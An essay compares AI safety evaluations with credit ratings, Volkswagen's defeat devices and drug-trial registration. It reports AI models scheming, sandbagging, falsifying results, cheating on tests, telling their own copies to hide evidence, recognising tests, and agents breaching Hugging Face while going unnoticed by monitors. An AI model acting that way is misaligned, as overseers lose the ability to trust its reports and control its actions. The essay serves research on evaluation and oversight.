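Selective release is hard to measure because the withheld results are not public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counts some of these results for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Models are ranked by scores based on these votes, and developers advertise high ranks.

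Some developers could privately test several variants of a model on the site and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. If that gap is typical, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 30 points too high through luck alone. This estimate is rough because it relies on one pair of copies.

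LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It argued that the variants differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest scorer is mostly picking a better model, which benefits users. It also said that it lists only models that developers release and new votes keep correcting their scores.

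The reply is right that choosing the best variant isn't the same as inflating its score. New votes should also gradually correct a score that started high by luck, as long as the public version is the one that visitors tested. But a developer gets most of its publicity on launch day, before many new votes arrive, and one with the resources to test 27 variants has an advantage over one that tests two. Readers would have been better informed if the leaderboard had shown how many variants each developer had tried. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, as did the leaderboard's operator.

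### Hiring audits that hardly anyone posted

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and post the results. An auditor calculates how often the tool selects each racial group and each sex, then divides each rate by the most-selected group's rate. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Nearly all of these audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

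The law lets employers decide whether their own software falls within its scope, so Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law or hiding bad results. An employer without a posted audit might use no such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might have seen a bad audit and then decided that its software is exempt. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and neither can the city without investigating.

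The high ratios could mean that employers withheld bad audits, but they could also mean that employers abandoned biased tools, which is what the law was meant to achieve. Auditors' records of how many audits these employers commissioned would help to settle the question. Withholding would be a minor problem if auditors had completed 20 audits for them, but a serious one if they had completed 100.

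New York had made publication compulsory, yet readers still couldn't infer anything when nothing was published. An AI law that required developers to publish every outside evaluation could fail in the same way if developers decided what counted as an evaluation.

### Bad results that developers did publish

Developers sometimes publish unfavorable results. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. In some tests, the model tried to write self-propagating worms and left hidden notes for future versions of itself.

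Apollo Research's findings about OpenAI's models have also been unflattering. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 submitted false measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly in tests to avoid losing abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research (Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. As a result, its estimate of the model's abilities ranged from about 11 hours of human work to more than 270, depending on how it counted the cheating.

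These cases show that developers sometimes approve unfavorable reports, but they may still withhold the worst ones. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, developers publish any score above 41, including some that are below average, and hide the lowest. Publishing a mildly embarrassing report can even make a developer look candid.

Some of the published findings were also less damaging than they sound. Anthropic did not release the version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had warned about, so it could present the finding as a problem caught in time. Apollo found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Developers would give much better evidence that they don't suppress bad news if they published an assessor's advice against releasing the version they were about to sell.

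Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, an assessor in Apollo's position would have needed written permission to disclose results from an early version, and few outsiders would have known those results existed.

### Registering evaluations in advance

Drug trials have had a similar problem. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to what journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, three were published as negative, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA considered only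 51% positive.

Turner and colleagues could work this out only because drug companies had to tell the FDA about a trial before they knew its result. A public register of AI evaluations would let relying parties do the same. Each entry would need to identify the assessor, the model version, the test, the number of attempts, the result that would count as a failure, and a date by which something would be published. The reader in the earlier example could then treat silence after that date almost as a failed test. European rules already apply part of this idea to bonds by making rating agencies disclose which issuers have asked them for a preliminary rating, including those that then chose another agency.

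Deciding in advance what counts as failure is as important as listing the test. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for classing a model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had registered them. A developer can still move a threshold later if nobody else can see it. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds but recognises that new tests may require changes. As a compromise, it suggests that developers show updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

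The November agreements already do some of this. Apollo has named four safety claims that it will check, including that OpenAI's training didn't encourage its models to subvert oversight. It has also promised two reports, so people will notice if either never appears. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a similar approach, in which assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated claims and publish the outcome.

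A register wouldn't cover tests that developers run on their own. A developer could try a dozen public tests in-house and commission outside versions of only those it expected to pass. It could also describe an early test as informal research, much as an issuer and a rating agency can avoid calling an early assessment a preliminary rating. Registration would work best if assessors made the entries themselves and refused to start work before doing so.

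### Whether assessors should mark down withheld evidence

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes the choice an assessor grading developers faces when one of them won't supply evidence. If the assessor makes its best guess, a developer whose evidence is surprisingly bad gains by withholding it. If it gives a low score for missing evidence, readers can't take its scores at face value, and developers can dismiss it as uninformed.

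He gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety. The site initially gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little about its security, and some people at Google DeepMind said the score made the site less credible. Employees could see protections that the site's author could not, so the low score looked to them like a mistake.

This kind of penalty fits security poorly, because Grossman and Milgrom assumed that disclosure has no downside for the company. Even a company with excellent security has reason not to describe it, since the description would help attackers. Google's silence was therefore weak evidence that its security was poor. The case for a penalty is much stronger when a developer has the result of a test it commissioned on a released model and could publish a short summary without helping anyone misuse the model. In the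 earlier table, silence lowers the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 12.5% if the test certainly took place, but only to 39% if it may not have.

An opinion column in the Financial Express suggests that when evidence has to stay secret, an independent security expert, rather than the developer, should decide how much to withhold. Under this proposal, the published report would still give the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement with the developer. The arrangement would work only if the developer couldn't replace the expert.

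Assessors could also give two scores, one based on the evidence they saw and another that assumes the missing evidence is bad. A developer with good evidence could remove the difference between the scores by showing that evidence to the assessor in confidence. If the assessor also listed what it had requested and the developer's stated reason for refusing, readers could decide for themselves how suspicious to be.

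## Products built to pass the assessor's test

If a developer builds a system to do well on an assessor's tests, the results will mislead even if the assessor is strict and the developer publishes every finding.

### Loan pools that met the rule

The bankers who built CDOs could use the rating agencies' software to see how different mixes of assets would be rated. Issuers of ordinary mortgage bonds had similar help. When Fitch upgraded its model for home loans in 2002, it advertised that issuers would have much more flexibility in choosing which loans to pool, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fitch's New Credit Enhancement Model Enables MBS Issuers to Mix and Match* (2002). An issuer could also infer an agency's rules from past ratings or hire someone who knew them. In 2010 New York's attorney general was reportedly investigating claims that large issuers had reverse-engineered rating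 models, sometimes with help from former agency employees.

Suppose an agency requires only that a pool's average credit score be at least 660. A borrower's chance of defaulting is 30% at a score of 580, 10% at 660, 3% at 740 and 2% at 820. Weak borrowers pay more interest, so the bank wants as many of them as the rule allows. The last column of the table is based on the bank selling 86% of each pool as AAA. As in the earlier example, the correlation is 0.05 and each default loses half the loan.

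| Borrowers in the pool | Average score | Expected defaults per 1,000 loans | Chance of a loss on the AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 660 | 660 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 500 at 580 and 500 at 740 | 660 | 165 | 2% |
| 666 at 580 and 334 at 820 | 660 | 206 | 13% |

All three pools meet the rule, but two-thirds of the borrowers in the last one are weak. The trick works because a borrower at 820 is barely safer than one at 740 but adds 80 more points to the total, so the pool can include another weak loan and still meet the rule.

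An agency can prevent this by estimating the risk of each loan separately, but issuers can then look for other risks that its model underestimates. Lending to borrowers with undocumented incomes may have been one such risk, since deals with many of these loans did worse than their ratings implied. But the agencies' mistakes could explain that even if no issuer exploited them, and it is unclear how much this kind of tuning inflated ratings.

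Keeping the model secret isn't obviously better, because outsiders can look for faults in a published model and secrecy favours issuers that can hire former analysts. In 2014 Moody's was planning to let issuers use the same loan-level model it used for its ratings, and presented this as a gain in transparency (Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Touts Transparency with Rating Model* (2014)).

### Cars that recognised the test

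Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and reducing them tends to produce more soot or use more fuel. Volkswagen programmed its cars to run their full emissions controls only during tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that about 590,000 cars in the US had this software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

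Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains how official testing missed this. American carmakers had to test their cars before sale and again once customers were driving them, and the EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. None of these tests revealed the problem, because finding it required a non-standard test. Europe relied more on government testing before sale and missed it too, so having someone other than the manufacturer run the test would not have been enough.

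The discovery was partly luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It wanted to test diesels sold in America to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work. In spring 2013 the centre tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in the laboratory and on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW could meet the standard, so Volkswagen couldn't claim that doing so was impossible.

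The researchers submitted their report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. Its engineers did not admit the truth to California's regulator until September 2015. The company later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

Regulators knew about defeat devices before the 2015 Volkswagen scandal. Yacobucci notes that the EPA had accused Volkswagen of using them in 1973, and seven makers of heavy-duty engines in 1998. The EPA did not announce that it would routinely screen for them until after the scandal.

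A gap between laboratory and road results doesn't prove that a carmaker cheated, because a manufacturer can tune an engine to the conditions of a test without giving the car a way to detect the test. The council had found other diesels that exceeded the limits on the road, but when Yacobucci wrote, only Volkswagen had been accused of using defeat devices.

### Training AI models towards a test

An AI developer that knows an assessor's tests can train its model on similar tasks. It can also train on the tests by accident, if they or their answers are on the internet and end up in the training data. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares Meta's model, Muse Spark, with its competitors on a set of machine-learning competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7, far above GPT-5.4 at 18.6 and Muse Spark at 15.8. But when Meta read the attempts, the two leading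 models seemed to be recalling winning solutions in some of them. Those models may still be better at machine-learning engineering, and Meta had an interest in finding a flattering explanation for its own low score.

A model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, even when it has not encountered that grader before. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward finishing a task even at the expense of honesty, while the other's implied that graders reward honesty. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

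The copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time with a version from early in training, and 87% and 9% of the time with a late version. As training went on, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed a grader wanted. These versions had received no safety training, so the figures can't be applied directly to models that OpenAI released. But they point to a problem for any assessor whose tests reward honesty, because an honest model and one trying to please the grader will get the same score.

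### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by showing 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. However, the study asked the models directly, so its results don't show how often models consider whether they are being tested without being asked, or how often they act on their conclusion.

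Assessors often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this can be misleading. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic's system card. But when the institute asked the models which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%. An assessor that counted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

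The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour comes from an experiment on o3 described in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When researchers deleted thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

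Other results are weaker. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with testing in Opus 4.6 and found a moderate increase in misbehaviour, mostly in helping with harmful requests. Rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero. Anthropic suggested an innocent explanation, which is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in real use as well as in tests.

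In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded, and in 14% it recognised a test of its alignment. Apollo Research initially found that the model seemed to deceive less when it recognised such a test, but revised this finding after a better analysis showed no consistent relationship within individual test scenarios. The original pattern arose because some scenarios were both easier to recognise as tests and less likely to produce deception.

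Tests with public materials may be especially easy to recognise. Apollo found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any other model it had tested. Meta then looked for effects on behaviour and found them in three of 20 evaluations, mostly external tests with publicly available materials. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Meta acknowledged that it couldn't rule out a model clever enough to make its results look credible.

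The comparison with Volkswagen holds only in part. Current models can often recognise a test, and at least one behaved better when it did, but the measured effects are much smaller than Volkswagen's fortyfold increase in pollution. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

### Two assessments without a usable answer

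Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output included so many remarks about possibly being in a test that Apollo didn't think it could learn much from the results. Better experiments would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. In its statement in the system card, published on February 5, Apollo said the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

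Apollo was right not to present a weak result as reassuring, and Anthropic was right to publish the statement. But Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, so the model's awareness of testing left Anthropic with one less piece of outside evidence and apparently didn't delay the release.

Apollo has judged other models by comparing them with earlier ones. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Such a comparison is useful if recognising tests affects all the models' results equally, but if the newer model is better at recognising them, the comparison will make it look safer than it is.

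METR had difficulty estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways.

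| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This is a reasonable way to measure honest work, but it may understate what a model could do if it solved the same tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

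Strictness can therefore work in a developer's favour. An assessor that gives no credit for cheating will rate the model as less capable, and a developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold would welcome that.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch anything worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR involved the model telling another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

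### How choosing assessors could reward apparent safety

Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are safe, but the developer can't tell which. One assessor uses familiar tests and another uses unfamiliar ones. Safe models pass either kind 90% of the time. Unsafe models pass the familiar tests 80% of the time, because they recognise those tests, but pass the unfamiliar ones only 30% of the time. Overall, the developer's models will pass the familiar tests 85% of the time and the unfamiliar ones 60% of the time.

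If the developer keeps going back to the assessor whose tests its models usually pass, it will end up with the familiar tests. A pass then raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to only 53%, whereas a pass on the unfamiliar tests would raise it to 75%. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The developer may believe that the other assessor's tests are unfair, and the assessor with the familiar tests may mark them strictly.

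Retraining could make this problem worse. If a developer adjusts a model until it passes, some adjustments will make the model safer and others will only make it better at recognising the test or pleasing the grader. The developer can't tell these apart with a familiar test, so it may keep both kinds.

There is evidence that models can distinguish many tests from real use, that training can make a model more responsive to what it predicts a grader will reward, and that o3 behaved worse when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. The argument also relies on two conjectures, that developers choose assessors because their models pass those assessors' tests, and that assessors with harder-to-recognise tests lose work as a result. Meta put Apollo's unflattering finding in the opening summary of its report, which is weak evidence against both.

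It is also unclear how much worse released models behave than their test results suggest. The nearest equivalent to a road test would be to watch them in ordinary use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators do this because it can reveal behaviour that pre-release tests miss. The West Virginia researchers could put their own instruments on a car and drive it, but an AI assessor would need the developer's permission to see how customers and employees use its models.

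## Scoring assessors when failures are not observed

Monitoring AI systems in ordinary use would also show which assessors had judged them well. Rating agencies face a similar check every year, because defaults among the companies they rated show how accurate the ratings were.

### How a rating agency is scored

Backtesting means comparing old assessments with what happened afterwards. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) does this for the companies S&P rated between 1981 and 2024. For each year, it counts how many of the companies with a given grade on January 1 defaulted by the end of December.

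| Grade on January 1 | Average share that defaulted within the year | Share in the worst year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC or lower | 26.12% | 49.46% |

On average, S&P put the grades in the right order, but the default rate for a single grade varies a lot from year to year. In 2007, 0.25% of B-rated companies defaulted, compared with 10.87% in 2009. S&P therefore scores its ranking separately, using the accuracy ratio that researchers used to compare Moody's with Rapid Ratings. A perfect ranking scores 100%. S&P averages 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven.

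Its one-year score for 2024 was 89.4%, largely because 97 of the 130 rated companies that defaulted had started the year at CCC or lower. An agency can earn a high score by downgrading companies that are already visibly failing, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

Identifying some defaults also requires judgment. In 2024, 59% of defaults were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gives its lenders much less than it promised. S&P decides which exchanges count as defaults, but the lenders at least know what they received.

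Backtesting needs a lot of data when failures are rare. Suppose a lenient agency gives BBB to companies that default at twice the usual annual rate of 0.14%. Across 6,500 ratings, each followed for a year, a sound agency would have about nine defaults and the lenient one about 18. If researchers treated 15 or more as a sign of leniency, they would catch the lenient agency about 80% of the time and wrongly accuse the sound one about 4% of the time. S&P rated only 1,349 companies at the start of 1981, so this test would have taken years. In practice it would take even longer, because recessions make companies default together.

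### Why AI safety assessments are harder to score

METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations of AI models between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. Even if none of the models had ever failed, 15 cases would reveal little about how good the assessments were.

Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent cases produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 30 comparable releases without a failure, that limit is about 10%. A true failure rate of 10% would produce such a record about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a failure.

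The rule also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If people noticed only half of failures, the limit after 30 clean releases would double to about 20%. If they noticed only one in 20, an assessor would have a 21% chance of a clean record even if all 30 systems had failed.

Thirty comparable releases would be hard to find anyway. Assessors change their tests as models improve, so a pass in 2024 isn't comparable to a pass in 2026. Assessors also seldom give probabilities. METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals may be sensible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often such a model would cause harm.

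Later events can show that an assessor was wrong to reassure people, but they can rarely show that it was right to warn them, because a warning can prevent the release that would have tested it. Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic didn't release it, so nobody will find out what that version would have done.

When something does go wrong, people can disagree about what failed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be hacked in the intended way, which gave agents with impossible tasks a reason to cheat. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking, and a shared software store let supposedly isolated agents exchange messages. The model, the test and the containment could each be partly to blame. Axios'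 *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents. About 700 agents took part, so it is also unclear whether to count the attack as one failure or 700.

Assessors are hardest to score on their forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 per release and another puts it at one in 100. Over 30 releases, the first estimate implies a 97% chance of no catastrophe and the second a 74% chance. Thirty releases without a catastrophe would therefore barely favour the first assessor, even though the two estimates differ tenfold.

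### When reputation keeps an assessor honest

An assessor that cares only about income has no reason to be lenient if

g ≤ δᵀ · d · V

where g is what it gains now from a lenient assessment, V is the future income it would lose if exposed, and d is the chance of exposure. T is the number of years before exposure, and δ is the value today of one unit of income a year from now. For an assessor that takes no fees, g and V could include access to models and donations.

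Suppose the assessor would lose 20 times what it gains from leniency (g = 1 and V = 20), and δ is 0.9. The table shows the expected loss from leniency. The assessor does better by being honest when this loss is above 1.

| Chance of exposure | Exposure after 3 years | Exposure after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.35 |

In this example, the chance of exposure matters more than the delay. If the chance is 50%, honesty is more profitable than leniency even when exposure takes 21 years. If the chance is 5%, leniency breaks even when exposure is immediate and is profitable with any delay.

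In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) use a formal model to examine whether concern for reputation could discipline rating agencies. In the model, it does so only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. An agency that relies on complex products is sometimes too lax, and always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. In support, they report that the AAA share of subprime mortgage securities rose over eight years, other things being equal. This fits only part of the record, because Ashcraft and colleagues found that the agencies became stricter until 2004. The model still gives reason to worry about assessors that specialise in advanced AI, because they may have no income from simpler work that they would lose if their reputation suffered.

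Reputation can also fail without anyone lying. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro 2010, published in a journal in 2013) models an agency that decides how much to spend on good analysts. Better analysts catch more bad investments, but the agency earns its fee only for a good rating, so each bad investment it catches costs it a fee. If it misses one and that investment defaults, it loses all its future income. Careful work is therefore worth paying for only if δ · p · V exceeds the fee, where p is the chance that a bad investment defaults. This is the earlier condition with a delay of one year.

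A rating agency does worse work in a boom, because fees are higher, fewer bad investments default and good analysts cost more. The incentive to cut quality is strongest when the agency expects the boom to end soon. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro quote an S&P employee who complained in October 2006 of a "severe understaffing situation" that didn't show up in the firm's revenue. AI assessors may face the same shortage of staff, because they compete for staff with the developers they assess.

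The model assumes that investors permanently abandon an agency after a single default on an investment it rated highly. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro acknowledge that regulation protected the big agencies from such a drastic response, and cite Arthur Andersen's collapse as an example of severe punishment in a similar business.

### Visible defaults did not save the mortgage ratings

Rating agencies failed badly in the 2000s even though anyone can see a missed payment. If observable defaults didn't keep them honest, the problem with AI assessment may not be the lack of observable failures.

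But investors couldn't see the defaults when it mattered, because many of the mortgage securities were new and performed well as long as house prices rose. S&P Global reports that 0.34% of companies with AAA ratings defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA structured securities, the broad class that includes mortgage bonds and CDOs. For companies, the agency had a long record to learn from and to defend. The comparison can't show how much of the tenfold gap was due to that record, because structured securities also brought in large fees and a single housing crash hit many of them at once.

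Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, instead blame regulators for relying on ratings, arguing that reputation would normally keep ratings sound. If a bank needs the letter grade to satisfy a rule, an agency can be wrong and still keep its customers, which makes V small. Even visible failures do little to keep ratings accurate if nobody punishes the agency for them.

Both explanations suggest that AI assessors need more than visible failures, though visible failures may still be necessary. Griffin and Tang showed that an agency's generous adjustments to CDO ratings were unsound partly by finding that those deals later suffered worse downgrades. A researcher who suspected an AI assessor of the same thing would usually have no comparable record to check.

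### The incidents of 2026 as partial defaults

Earlier assessments can be compared with the AI incidents of 2026, although none of those incidents was a catastrophe. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before OpenAI's agents began the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR assessed the model's character well, since it had already reported the cheating and concealment. In July, agents worked together for days to fool the test's automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

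METR did less well on whether OpenAI would notice. It had been somewhat reassured about the company's monitoring, but agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express reports that they hacked through several systems for two months without anyone realising. In METR's defence, it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, while about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. It is unclear whether any outsider had assessed that model.

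One comparison isn't enough to score METR, and few others are possible. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the 2026 breaches only because the companies chose to disclose them. They want the government to license independent verifiers, which gives them a reason to make this claim, and they somewhat overstate it for Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity. The claim fits Anthropic better, because its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier and it found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had not made that announcement, those failures might never have counted against anyone.

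Incident counts are growing. METR documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80, according to ITPro. Outsiders can't turn these counts into failure rates because they don't know how many times developers ran their agents without trouble, whereas S&P knows how many companies it rated each year. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't look. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

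Some of the breaches, such as those linked to Irregular's misconfigurations, count more directly against the assessor. Freedman and Hadfield say that a contractor caused Anthropic's by accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet. Such mistakes help score how safely a firm runs its tests, particularly if the firm also discloses how many tests it ran without a breach. They don't show whether its verdicts are lenient, because a firm could contain every model and still give each client the verdict it wanted.

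### What the Hugging Face investigation could establish

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, needed OpenAI's permission to establish what happened at Hugging Face. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

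OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An outsider would most need answers to those questions to score the people who had assessed OpenAI's models or monitoring beforehand.

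The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. One agent summarised a case in which an attacker had disguised malicious code with an innocent description, but didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". He and his colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

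OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice when they found gaps. On the first visit, they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third, they had records from most of the agents that had used the main message board and had substantially expanded and revised their report. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public record of the incident would have been much less complete.

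Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Assessors rarely admit this kind of pressure, and METR's candour makes its report more trustworthy. But the pressure means that even the record of a failure, which others might use to score earlier assessments, can depend on the goodwill of the company responsible.

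### Tests with known answers

Researchers can create failures instead of waiting for them. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known errors in the system that graded it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered, but the study does show that assessors can be tested on a problem with a known answer.

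Later tests have been harder. At the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones.

Twenty planted flaws would be enough to separate a good assessor from a mediocre one. An assessor that finds 90% of flaws will find at least 16 of the 20 about 96% of the time, while one that finds 60% will do so only 5% of the time. The set would also need sound models, because otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by failing every model.

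A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, or may differ in other ways. The bigger problem is that an announced test measures an assessor's skill but not its leniency, because an assessor that is lenient with paying clients has good reason to be strict when it knows it is being tested. To measure leniency, a developer would have to submit a flawed model as an ordinary job, without telling the assessor, and then let someone else publish the result. Few developers would volunteer to do this, because they benefit from lenient assessments.

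### Repeat assessments and forecasts

A second assessor could instead repeat a random sample of real assessments, like the back-checks in Gujarat. Suppose one assessment in five is repeated, and repeats expose half of the lenient assessments they cover within a year. The chance of exposure is then 10%, and with the earlier figures the expected loss from leniency is 1.8 times the gain (0.9 × 0.1 × 20). If repeats exposed only a quarter, the expected loss would fall to 0.9 times the gain, and leniency would be profitable again. The second assessor therefore has to be good at detecting leniency, and it needs at least as much access as the first. Repeats also won't expose a mistake that both assessors make.

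Assessors could make their work easier to score by giving probabilities for specific events. For example, an assessor might give a 5% chance that a model will break into an outside company's systems within six months. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if no break-in occurs and 0.9025 if one does.

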